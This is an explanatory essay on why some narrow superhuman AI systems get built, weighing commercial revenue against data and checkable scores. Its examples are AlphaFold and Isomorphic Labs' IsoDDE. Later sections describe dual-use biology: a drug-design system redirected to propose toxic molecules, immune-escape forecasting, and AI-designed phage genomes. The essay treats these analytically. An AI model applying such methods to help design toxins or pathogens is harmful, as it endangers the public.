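# Commercial Demand and Which Narrow Superhuman AI Systems Get Built

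## How expected revenue steers invention

A narrow AI system is a program built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting how a drug binds to a protein. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Narrow systems have the longer history. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the usual example, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits such specialisation with making early progress tractable, before a clear trend towards general-purpose models. People still build narrow systems, and a few do their one task better than any human.

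AlphaFold is probably the best-known narrow superhuman system. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which it does more accurately than the most capable scientists. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues that puts AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish at the top level, "superhuman", because they outperform every human at their tasks. Deep Blue is one level down, with the top 1% of skilled adults. A weakness of the scale is that in many fields no expert works unaided, so beating an unaided human proves little. A fairer test compares the system with the best human experts or the best earlier tools they use, and specifies what is being measured. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes, but how good it is at finding medicines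 has to be measured separately.

Some AI capabilities matter a great deal to people who will never buy them. A hazard-adjacent capability is one that somebody builds for a legitimate use but that also brings large-scale harm closer. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives the example of AI that speeds up medical research across the board, which could also help someone engineer a biological weapon. A coordination-relevant capability helps parties find a deal, agree on it, monitor it or keep it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine AI arms inspectors that rival states could trust not to leak what they see. They also warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique hold on to power, and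 that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

Expected revenue may explain which of these abilities arrive first. On this view, builders pay for a bespoke system when they can collect enough of its value as income, so well-funded industries get theirs before others do. IFP puts it bluntly: "whatever is easiest and most profitable to build will be built first". Ease and profitability are separate factors, and a system can have one without the other. A system is profitable when it has buyers with money, and easy to build when the builder has plenty of data and a quick way to check answers. When an industry has both, it is hard to tell which one led builders to serve it early.

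### Why builders pass up useful inventions

The standard account of why markets underfund research comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Research is risky because nobody knows in advance what it will turn up, and insurance against failure would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Appropriability, the share of an invention's value to society that its maker can collect as income, is also limited. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, everyone who uses it for that purpose benefits, and so does the next inventor who thinks of trying a related metal, but no patent office could find and charge them all.

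Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Since reusing information costs almost nothing, its efficient price is about zero, which funds no research. For these reasons, Arrow expected a free market to underinvest in invention, most severely in basic research, whose only use is as an input to other research. He thought some of the money would have to come from governments or other bodies that don't seek profit.

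A perfect patent wouldn't fully fix this, as Arrow showed by comparing a small cost saving with a large one. In an example with invented numbers, a competitive industry sells a good at its unit cost of $60, and buyers take 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, or 40 units. An inventor who cuts the unit cost to $50 can charge producers a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60 and the inventor earns $400, which is the entire realised benefit. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable royalty is $45, the price drops to $55, and the inventor earns $2,025. But buyers also gain about $212 from the lower price, which the inventor can't collect, so the inventor keeps only part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively took this as a sign that markets are biased against major inventions.

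Real inventors keep a far smaller share of the value they create than the inventors in this model do. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. This figure is an average over most of the private economy, so it can't be used to predict what any one product will earn.

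People still invented plenty of things in those years. A small share of an enormous value can be a lot of money. An invention is profitable to build if the builder's share of its value exceeds the builder's cost, and two imaginary tools show how much the size of that share matters.

Suppose two AI tools are each worth $1 billion to society and cost $50 million to build. The first is software that drug companies license. Its builder collects 20% of the value, or $200 million, for a profit of $150 million. The second helps neighbouring countries settle border disputes. Its benefits are spread over millions of people who will never be billed, so its builder collects only 0.5%, or $5 million, and loses $45 million. Only the first tool gets built, even though either would leave society $950 million better off.

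The break-even share here is 5%, the cost divided by the value. Three changes to the example are worth making.

Arrow's first problem, risk, can stop a project even in a rich industry. If the drug software has only a one-in-five chance of working, its expected income falls to $40 million, and a builder who goes by expected profit drops it too.

Cost matters as much as revenue. If a general-purpose model already does most of the job, and adapting it for border disputes costs $4 million instead of $50 million, then $5 million of income is enough to justify the work, even though customers' willingness to pay hasn't changed. General-purpose models keep lowering the cost of special-purpose tools, which seriously complicates the claim that revenue decides which ones get built.

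Finally, suppose the drug software also makes it easier to design a poison, and the expected damage to strangers is $2 billion. Society is now much worse off if the tool exists, but the builder still expects a profit of $150 million unless a law or a court makes it pay for some of the damage. Leading AI companies do have some reasons to prevent misuse, as IFP acknowledges, but the risk to the public could far outweigh them. The same gap between private and public returns that holds back useful tools when appropriability is low also allows dangerous ones to be built.

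### Two tests from medicine

The theory needs evidence that expected revenue influences research. A correlation between sales and invention is not enough, because good products also create large markets. If heart drugs sell well and firms keep inventing them, the inventions may have caused the sales.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used demography to get around this. They estimated how use of each category of drug varies with age, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market for each category changed as the American population aged and its income changed. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew, for reasons unrelated to chemistry. The outcome they measured was new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

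Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, a stricter test of novelty, the increase was 4% to 6%. These effects look too large, but Acemoglu and Linn point out that in another data source, a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. Innovation is therefore roughly proportional to the market when measured by actual sales. Since research takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval, the timing also suggests that firms respond to changes in the market 10 to 20 years before those changes happen.

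This evidence has two limits. The extra drugs may be less useful than the earlier ones, as Acemoglu and Linn point out, so 4% more drugs need not mean 4% more health. Drugs also fit the revenue explanation better than most inventions would, because patents work unusually well there and a bigger market therefore means more income for the inventor. In a field where the builder keeps half a percent of the value, a growing need may lead to little extra invention.

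The model behind the study is useful beyond medicine. In its simplest form,

n = δπ − r,

where n is the rate at which new drugs of some type appear, δ (delta) is the number of innovations that a dollar of research yields per year, π (pi) is the yearly profit from owning the best drug of that type, which rises in proportion to the market, and r is the interest rate. If the right-hand side is negative, n is zero. Take an interest rate of 5% and let δπ equal 0.25: a new drug appears every five years on average. Shrink the market to a fifth of its size and δπ is 0.05, which leaves nothing. Research stops entirely, however much the patients need it.

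This equation multiplies profit by research productivity, δ, so a lucrative market attracts no work on a problem that research can't solve, while a very tractable problem can attract work even if its market is modest. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that differences in δ could matter most, leaving market size with only a small effect, and that only data can settle the question. Their results hold when they control for several sources of such differences, including advances in biotechnology. Nobody has run an equivalent study for AI systems.

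The second test concerns delay. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked why so many cancer drugs treat people who are close to death and so few prevent cancer or treat it early. Trials of a new cancer drug usually have to show that patients live longer, which takes a long time if most patients survive for years anyway. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a public body, paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised prostate cancer. An American patent lasts 20 years, and firms generally file for one when they discover a drug, so an 18-year trial uses up nearly all of it.

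The same pattern appears in the register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. It lists nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread (five-year survival of about 10%), just over 6,000 for localised cancers (about 70%), and roughly 500 for prevention. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer barely changed the pattern.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers get less research because the science is harder. For some cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measure that stands in for survival. Among those cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. They may differ from other cancers in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that much of the missing research was feasible and that the wait to measure survival deterred firms. Public trials also declined as the wait grew, though less steeply than private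 ones. The estimated loss was about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

The study cannot separate the effect of expiring patents from that of impatient managers. Its finding about surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures of success, is the most relevant to which AI systems get built. Using them was associated with a different pattern of private research, even though neither wealth nor illness had increased.

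### Markets with gaps, and the order of arrival

Unlike a drug, which can stay undeveloped for decades if nobody works on it, an AI tool that nobody builds this year may become a cheap side project once general-purpose models improve. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from roughly this idea. They expect market forces to produce most valuable AI applications fairly soon after the technology allows, and they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades.

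But markets take time and leave gaps. Forethought suggests that a deliberate push might speed up an application by only weeks or a few months if the money is obvious or the application is in fashion. A push could save many months or even years if the incentive is weaker, the application is harder to picture, or something other than AI is holding it back. These are judgements by two informed people, and Forethought gives no example of an application whose delay was measured.

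When AI improves quickly, its abilities can change considerably within a few months, and a small shift in timing can reverse the order in which a risky capability and its remedy arrive. Suppose a tool that makes dangerous viruses easier to design will be ready in 18 months, and a system for screening suspicious DNA orders will be ready in 24. Speeding up the screening system by eight months would make it arrive first, while speeding it up by four would still leave it second but cut the exposed period from six months to two. Deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential development. If Forethought's guesses are about right, it is best tried on tools whose buyers have little money, since extra effort can speed those up the most. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says the market might cancel out the effort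 after a year or two, but whether it does depends on how the funding is provided.

The argument works better for some dangers than others. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* observes that in cybersecurity, the AI that finds holes in software for an attacker can also find them for the defender. Defence therefore can't be developed before offence, and the advantage goes to whoever uses the shared capability faster. In biology, IFP wants faster work on vaccines and on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, but it expects these defences to be deployed slowly compared with the spread of the worst pandemics. Since they can't protect people until they are deployed, IFP also wants limits on who can get hold of the dangerous capability in such cases.

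Forethought's list of ways to speed up a tool's development begins with collecting data and devising good measures of performance, rather than with better access to rich customers. This is in some tension with the idea that revenue mainly determines which tools get built.

### The rival explanation

Superhuman systems may appear wherever there is a large dataset and a cheap, fast, automatic measure of success that can train and test a system without human judges. If so, it hardly matters who pays. IFP expects rapid progress where training data are abundant, as in protein design, or where no physical step slows the work, as in algorithm design. It expects less progress in particle physics, where every new batch of data needs an accelerator.

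The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, has the boldest version. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A good score has five properties:

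- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the score tracks real quality closely;
- it ranks answers by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

These systems learn by making an attempt, receiving a score, and being adjusted slightly by the training procedure towards whatever scored well. After millions of rounds, a program can overtake any human teacher, because it no longer depends on one. If each score takes a year to come back, training barely gets started. Wei's example of a hopeless task is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which, like cancer prevention, takes years to test.

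As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by Wei's own account, benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular, so the famous ones would be checkable anyway. The mechanism is still convincing because it explains better than revenue can why AI mastered board games, which can be scored perfectly but have a small market.

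Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s and 1970s, when a number of studies concluded that market demand "calls forth" innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and found much of the work seriously flawed. The studies defined "demand" so broadly that nearly any influence could count. Some examined how existing inventions spread rather than why they were invented, and some looked only at successes. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that demand is necessary but not sufficient for innovation, and that ignoring the role of basic research gives governments a bad reason to stop funding it.

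Two of these warnings apply directly to AI. The first is to use the word "demand" narrowly. Commercial demand means the revenue or savings that a builder can expect from private buyers or from its own use of a system. The world badly needs fewer wars, but that need is not commercial demand. The second warning is that a list of impressive systems with rich customers would prove nothing by itself. The evidence must also include cases where the customers were rich but no good system appeared, and cases where a good system appeared without rich customers.

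Acemoglu and Linn answered part of the criticism 25 years later by using a narrow measure of demand from outside the drug industry. They didn't show that demand alone is enough to produce invention, and their own equation implies that it isn't.

The two explanations also overlap, because data and scores cost money. Programmers can check code automatically once somebody has written thorough tests for it. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like chains that might replace failing antibiotics, have no comparable dataset. Resistant infections kill over 1.2 million people a year, yet researchers have only a few thousand tested sequences to train on, by IFP's account. The lack of data explains why there is no AlphaFold for peptides, but not why nobody has collected the data. Arrow would answer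 that a dataset is information, which is useful to everybody and hard to charge for. So revenue may matter most when data is collected, years before anyone trains a model. If a public body pays for that stage, people can easily overlook its role and credit the resulting system to technology or the market.

Cases where the explanations disagree are the most informative. If a task has wealthy buyers but no usable score, the revenue account predicts that someone will build a superhuman system anyway, or pay to create the score. The data account predicts that someone will build a system for a task with an excellent score even if it has hardly any buyers, whereas the revenue account predicts a delay. Five questions help sort real cases.

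1. **Who pays?** It may be a customer, a government, a donor, or a company that wants the system for its own business. A company with other profits may also pay for prestige or curiosity, which a strict revenue account would miss.
2. **Who collects the value?** The total benefit matters less than the builder's share of it, as the two imaginary tools show.
3. **What data exist?** It also matters who paid for them, and whether they were meant for AI at all.
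4. **What scores success?** A score that comes back in seconds supports a different kind of training from one that takes a season, and a fast score that tracks the real goal badly may produce a system that is superhuman at the wrong thing.
5. **What harm lies near?** The builder's accounts won't show this one, so the answer has to come from looking at what else the same ability could do, and at how much further work a malicious user would need.

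## Drug design and Isomorphic Labs

Drug companies are close to ideal customers for AI builders. They have plenty of money, and patents let them keep an unusually large share of a medicine's value. Acemoglu and Linn found that they also invent more when their markets grow. If revenue decides which narrow systems get built, the effect should be easiest to see in drug design.

Drug design is also where AlphaFold became a business. Isomorphic Labs, a London company, told a British parliamentary committee that it came out of DeepMind in 2021 "following the AlphaFold breakthrough". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, and also runs it.

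### From a protein's shape to a drug

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Researchers traditionally find the shape by experiment, often by crystallizing the protein and exposing it to X-rays, which can take months or years. Structure prediction calculates the shape instead, as AlphaFold 2 did for single proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced in 2024, added DNA, RNA and small molecules, so drug researchers could see how a possible drug might attach to its target (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

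A small-molecule drug such as aspirin also needs a place to bind, usually a hollow in the protein's surface called a binding pocket. If nobody can find a pocket, a company will probably pick another target. Some pockets, called cryptic pockets, open only when the right molecule binds, so they don't appear in the structure of the protein on its own.

Then there is binding affinity, or how tightly the molecule holds on. Chemists often express it as a dissociation constant, K_d, which is the concentration of drug at which half the copies of the protein have a drug molecule attached. At any concentration C,

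fraction of the protein occupied = C / (C + K_d).

Suppose a drug reaches a concentration of 10 nanomolar. It would occupy half of its target molecules if its K_d is also 10 nanomolar, but only about 1% if its K_d is 1,000 nanomolar. A much larger dose could make up for weak binding, but the extra drug may bind to other proteins and cause side effects.

The traditional way to calculate affinity is to simulate the physics. In free energy perturbation (FEP), a computer models the atoms of the protein, the drug and the surrounding water, gradually changes one drug molecule into another, and adds up the change in energy. The energy gives the affinity through

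ΔG = RT ln K_d,

where ΔG is the free energy of binding, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in ΔG makes the estimate of K_d wrong by a factor of about five, so small errors matter.

FEP is accurate enough to be useful, but it's slow. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each prediction takes many hours on a graphics chip and requires expert calibration and a good experimental structure to start from. Libraries of drug-like molecules are growing into the trillions. At ten hours per molecule (an illustrative figure), one chip would need more than 1,100 years to evaluate a million of them. A model that gives the same answer in seconds would let a company search far more widely and make fewer useless compounds in the laboratory.

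### The results of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, a technical report on its drug design engine. IsoDDE does all the jobs above. A trade-press summary, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, gives the main figures. One comparison is with Boltz-2, an open model that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2025.

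| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, hardest group | Drug–protein structures predicted successfully | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| 334 new antibody–target pairs | Structures predicted with high accuracy | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| FEP+ 4 | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.85 | FEP+ (physics-based): 0.78 |
| OpenFE | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.73 | FEP+ (physics-based): 0.72 |
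| CASP16 affinity task | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Pocket finding, all pockets | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.75 | P2Rank (open-source): 0.51 |
| Pocket finding, cryptic pockets | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.17 | P2Rank (open-source): 0.10 |

Runs N' Poses tests whether a model can place a drug in a protein unlike any it has seen before. It groups the test structures by their similarity to the training data, and the hardest group scores 0 to 20 out of 100. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on this group, but still failed on half of it. The gap between the two models narrows on more familiar structures, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The hardest group matters most commercially, because a company that wants the first drug against a new target has few examples to work from.

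Antibodies are immune proteins that bind to a specific target, and drugs made from them sell for tens of billions of pounds a year. The test measures how closely the predicted contact surface between antibody and target matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.8 counts as high accuracy. IsoDDE reached high accuracy 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. Its rate rose from 39% to 59% when Isomorphic ran the model from 1,000 random starting points per structure, so a company can gain some accuracy by paying for more computing.

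The affinity results are correlations between predictions and measurements, where 1 means that the two lie on a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. IsoDDE clearly wins on FEP+ 4, with about 72% against 61% for the physics-based method, but the two are practically tied on OpenFE, at 53% and 52%. IsoDDE did this without an experimental crystal structure, which FEP needs, and by Isomorphic's account it took a fraction of the time and cost. For a drug company, those savings might be worth more than a slight gain in accuracy.

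The contest result is a bit less impressive than it looks. CASP16 was a blind test in 2024, in which entrants submitted predictions before they could see the answers. Isomorphic published its score in 2026, so it apparently ran the test after the contest ended.

Physics-based methods are also improving. *LAO+* (Ansari, Hédin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation method that reached a correlation of 0.87 with experiment on 28 drug–protein pairs, with a typical error of 0.83 kilocalories per mole, or a factor of about four in K_d. These figures can't be used to rank it against IsoDDE, because the two were tested on different molecules. But the claim "beats physics-based methods" applies only to particular methods on particular tests, and it may not stay true.

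The pocket score combines the share of flagged places that are real binding sites with the share of real sites the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. IsoDDE scores well above the open-source tool overall, but both do badly on cryptic pockets. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gives a more encouraging example with cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for disposal. For 15 years, researchers thought the main way to drug cereblon was through the pocket that thalidomide uses. An experiment recently revealed a second, cryptic pocket, and IsoDDE located both from the amino acid sequence alone. This is a single case, and Isomorphic already knew where both pockets were when it chose the example.

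IsoDDE is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best earlier tools at several steps of drug design. Its lead is large on unfamiliar structures but small on some affinity tests.

### What the company kept private

Google DeepMind had described the AlphaFold models in detail in journal articles and given other researchers access, but Isomorphic released neither IsoDDE nor a usable description of how it works. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details." Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, attributed the results to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, and said the company did not plan to reveal more.

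The biggest unknown for outsiders is how much of the improvement came from the drug industry's private structures. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had spent a lot of effort trying to get them. In the same article, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, Isomorphic's director of machine learning said its data strategy combines public data, synthetic data and sources the company will try to license. Jaderberg said the company also has other versions of the engine, with different data, for work with partners.

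Pandit and colleagues' model, STORM, has no information about three-dimensional shape. It was trained on 1.7 million affinity measurements from two public databases and learned how the affinities of similar molecules relate to each other. It did about as well as Boltz-2 on FEP+ 4 and OpenFE, even though close relatives of the test proteins had been removed from the training data, and it ran more than 100,000 times faster. If a model can do this well using old measurements, a private archive of them could be a large advantage, and a high score might reflect a better archive rather than a better method. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison for this reason. In Isomorphic's defence, IsoDDE's affinity scores held steady whether or not the test molecules were similar to the training set.

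Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still getting gains from public data. A later model, OpenDDE, supports him at least in part. A group at Aureka AI Research released it openly in July 2026, having trained it largely on the Protein Data Bank and other public collections. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes the model. On the antibody part of a benchmark called FoldBench, OpenDDE got 70% of structures right, compared with about 76% for IsoDDE and 48% for AlphaFold 3. The comparison is rough because the teams may have run their models differently. OpenDDE also doesn't predict affinity yet, so it doesn't show whether public data is enough for that task, where private data matters most.

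### Who has paid so far

Isomorphic signed its first two partnerships, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024. BioWorld reported a headline figure of $3 billion for the two deals. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, together under 3% of that figure, and much of the rest depends on reaching research milestones. Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025, Johnson & Johnson signed one in January 2026, and Merck followed in November 2026 with a cancer project. Merck will supply data for the engine to run on and will handle the trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

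Isomorphic also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. It plans to license them out after early trials (Fortune, 2025).

This business model partly avoids the problem Arrow described, that buyers can't judge information before they have it and don't need to pay for it afterwards. Isomorphic mostly uses its predictions to design molecules, which a company can patent, rather than selling the predictions themselves, and partners pay most of the money only if the molecules succeed. Keeping the engine secret also helps with this problem. Academic groups and rival companies copied AlphaFold 3's approach within about a year of its publication, and a company that hopes to earn back billions has an obvious reason to prevent that from happening again.

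Investors have put in far more than customers have:

- $600 million in March 2025, in the first round open to outsiders, which the venture firm Thrive Capital led;
- $2.1 billion in May 2026, again led by Thrive, with Alphabet and its venture arm GV investing alongside newcomers that included Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund;
- $5 billion in November 2026, led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with all the existing investors taking part.

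That brings the investment to $7.7 billion, more than 90 times the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis. The investors, some of which are part of Alphabet, are betting on future commercial demand, so their money doesn't show that the demand exists now. But because they are betting on drug revenue, the investment is decent evidence that expected income pays for IsoDDE's growth. Nobody has yet been able to check whether the engine produces better medicines, and the investment is poor evidence that it does.

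### Still no human trial

Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. The company missed that target, and in January 2026 he moved it to the end of 2026, as Reuters reported from Davos in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

By early December 2026, Isomorphic Labs had not announced a first human trial. In its funding announcement of 17 November, the company wrote of "positive preclinical results" and of moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It didn't publish the results, name the drug it would test first in people or give a date for the first dose. The company could still meet its revised target, but it had only a few weeks left.

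No other company had won full FDA approval for an AI-designed drug either as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation together with machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus's drug is well ahead of any from the company with the record scores, even though Nimbus used older tools.

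The scores don't translate quickly into medicines. According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% pass the second and 25% to 30% pass the third. Together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter trials reach an application for approval. A drug can bind its target perfectly and still fail because the target matters little for the disease, or because the drug is toxic in a way nobody thought to test for. Affinity is a useful automatic score partly because it leaves out these problems. IsoDDE can raise the number and quality of molecules that reach a trial, but the trial still takes years.

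### How much of this demand explains

AlphaFold came before the drug business, and drug revenue had little to do with its development, so revenue alone doesn't explain why it was built. DeepMind was a research laboratory with no drug to sell, and Google funded it from its other businesses. DeepMind needed two things that it couldn't easily have made itself, and others had already built both, mostly with public money.

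AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures determined by experiment. Researchers began depositing structures there in 1971, decades before anyone could have planned for AlphaFold, and still do. Governments have paid most of the archive's running costs and funded a large part of the experiments.

The other was a fair test, which CASP provided. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) describes CASP as a community experiment that assesses prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. They give entrants only the sequences and later compare the predictions with the real structures. Biologists already trusted the contest, so AlphaFold 2's result in the 2020 round persuaded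 them that the method worked.

Alphabet launched Isomorphic the next year, which a defender of the revenue account could cite as evidence that it expected revenue from drugs. But DeepMind put AlphaFold's predicted structures in a free database, an odd choice if it planned to charge for them. By Isomorphic Labs' count, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database. A better argument for the revenue account is that governments paid for the experimental protein structures partly because medicine needed them. This is probably true, but it was public money spent on a public need, and stretching "demand" to cover it would repeat the mistake that Mowery and Rosenberg criticized.

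The next advance, Boltz-2, doesn't fit neatly either. Pandit and colleagues credit it as the first model to combine structure prediction like AlphaFold 3's with affinity prediction. A drug company, Recursion, worked on it with the MIT team, so commercial interest played some part. But its weights were free to download, and it came out months before Isomorphic published anything on affinity.

Commercial demand is much better at explaining what happened once the method worked. It accounts for billions of dollars of investment and for an engine that covers several steps of drug design, including dull but valuable ones like ranking similar molecules. It also fits the decline in openness. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, but at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website for non-commercial use, and later released the code to academics. IsoDDE is closed. This pattern suggests a commercial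 motive, though worry about misuse might be another, since models of molecules can help people design harmful ones.

An open model came close to IsoDDE's published antibody results five months later, which suggests that commercial money brought this ability only a little sooner. That estimate is shaky, because Isomorphic may have had its results long before it published them, and the OpenDDE team had IsoDDE's scores as a target. The lead could be longer for affinity, where no open model can yet be shown to match IsoDDE.

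The UK Sovereign AI Fund's stake in Isomorphic is a very different kind of public money from the funding behind the Protein Data Bank. The fund joined the May 2026 round, three months after Isomorphic had published IsoDDE's results, and invested again in November. Sovereign AI (2026) said that it backs founders who push the frontiers of AI and build in Britain, and offered help with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. It didn't say how much it had invested. Isomorphic described the November round as oversubscribed, meaning that private investors offered more than it wanted to take. The public stake may earn British taxpayers a return and help to keep the company in London, but IsoDDE would very likely have been built without it.

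## Biological design tools that could help make weapons

Drug companies need molecules that treat a disease without poisoning the patient, so they pay for software that predicts toxicity. That software also gave biosecurity researchers their best-known example of a commercial capability that is close to a dangerous one. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a drug-design system at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company normally used toxicity predictions to steer the system away from harmful molecules. While preparing an international security conference talk on how drug-discovery AI could be misused, the team rewarded toxicity instead. The system proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours (Suuberg, 2022, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*).

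Co-author Filippa Lentzos worked at King's College London, whose *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. The case suggests that commercial demand produces dangerous capabilities, but most of the biological tools that have caused concern since then have a different history, and science funders paid for many of them.

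### Why a safety filter works in both directions

A drug-design system of this kind combines a generator, which proposes molecules, with a predictor, which scores each one for some property, such as likely toxicity. Toxicity scores rank the molecules from safest to most poisonous, and the user decides which end of the list to search. Making the predictor better at identifying safe molecules will usually make it better at identifying poisonous ones too, because both tasks depend largely on learning what makes a molecule toxic.

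A model that forecasts which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system is useful to a vaccine designer, who wants a vaccine that still works next year. The same forecast could also help someone trying to make a virus that evades the vaccine. There is no obvious way to build a model that helps only the vaccine designer.

False alarms make the harmful use harder than the protective one, though. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 is extremely poisonous, and a predictor flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (these numbers are invented). A drug company that discards every flagged molecule removes 90% of the extremely poisonous ones and loses only 1% of the rest. Someone looking for poisons gets a list that is more than 99% false alarms, and can't tell which entries are real without making and testing them.

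False alarms offer only partial protection, which shrinks as predictors improve. The 40,000 candidates included known chemical weapons, so the scores clearly contained some real information. They also included new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic, but nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a system but didn't show that the new molecules are toxic. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone could manufacture them, keep them stable or deliver them to a target, all of which take equipment and skill that a list of structures doesn't provide. The team also didn't compare the system with expert chemists, so it's unclear whether it was superhuman in anything except speed.

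Commercial demand explains this case fairly well. Drugs that turn out to be toxic cost their makers a lot of money, so a good toxicity predictor has obvious buyers. However, some of the funding was public, as Urbina and colleagues acknowledged grants from the US National Institutes of Health for developing and applying their machine learning software.

### Designing viruses that infect bacteria

Toxicity predictors deal with small molecules. Newer tools, usually called biological design tools, work on proteins, genes and whole genomes. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, reported that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

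The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text, to generate thousands of candidate genomes. They then filtered the candidates and built the most promising ones in the laboratory. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team built 285 designs, and 16 of them, or about 6%, produced phages that could reproduce and kill *E. coli*. In direct competition, some of the 16 beat ΦX174, the natural phage the team had based the work on. The main medical appeal is that a mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

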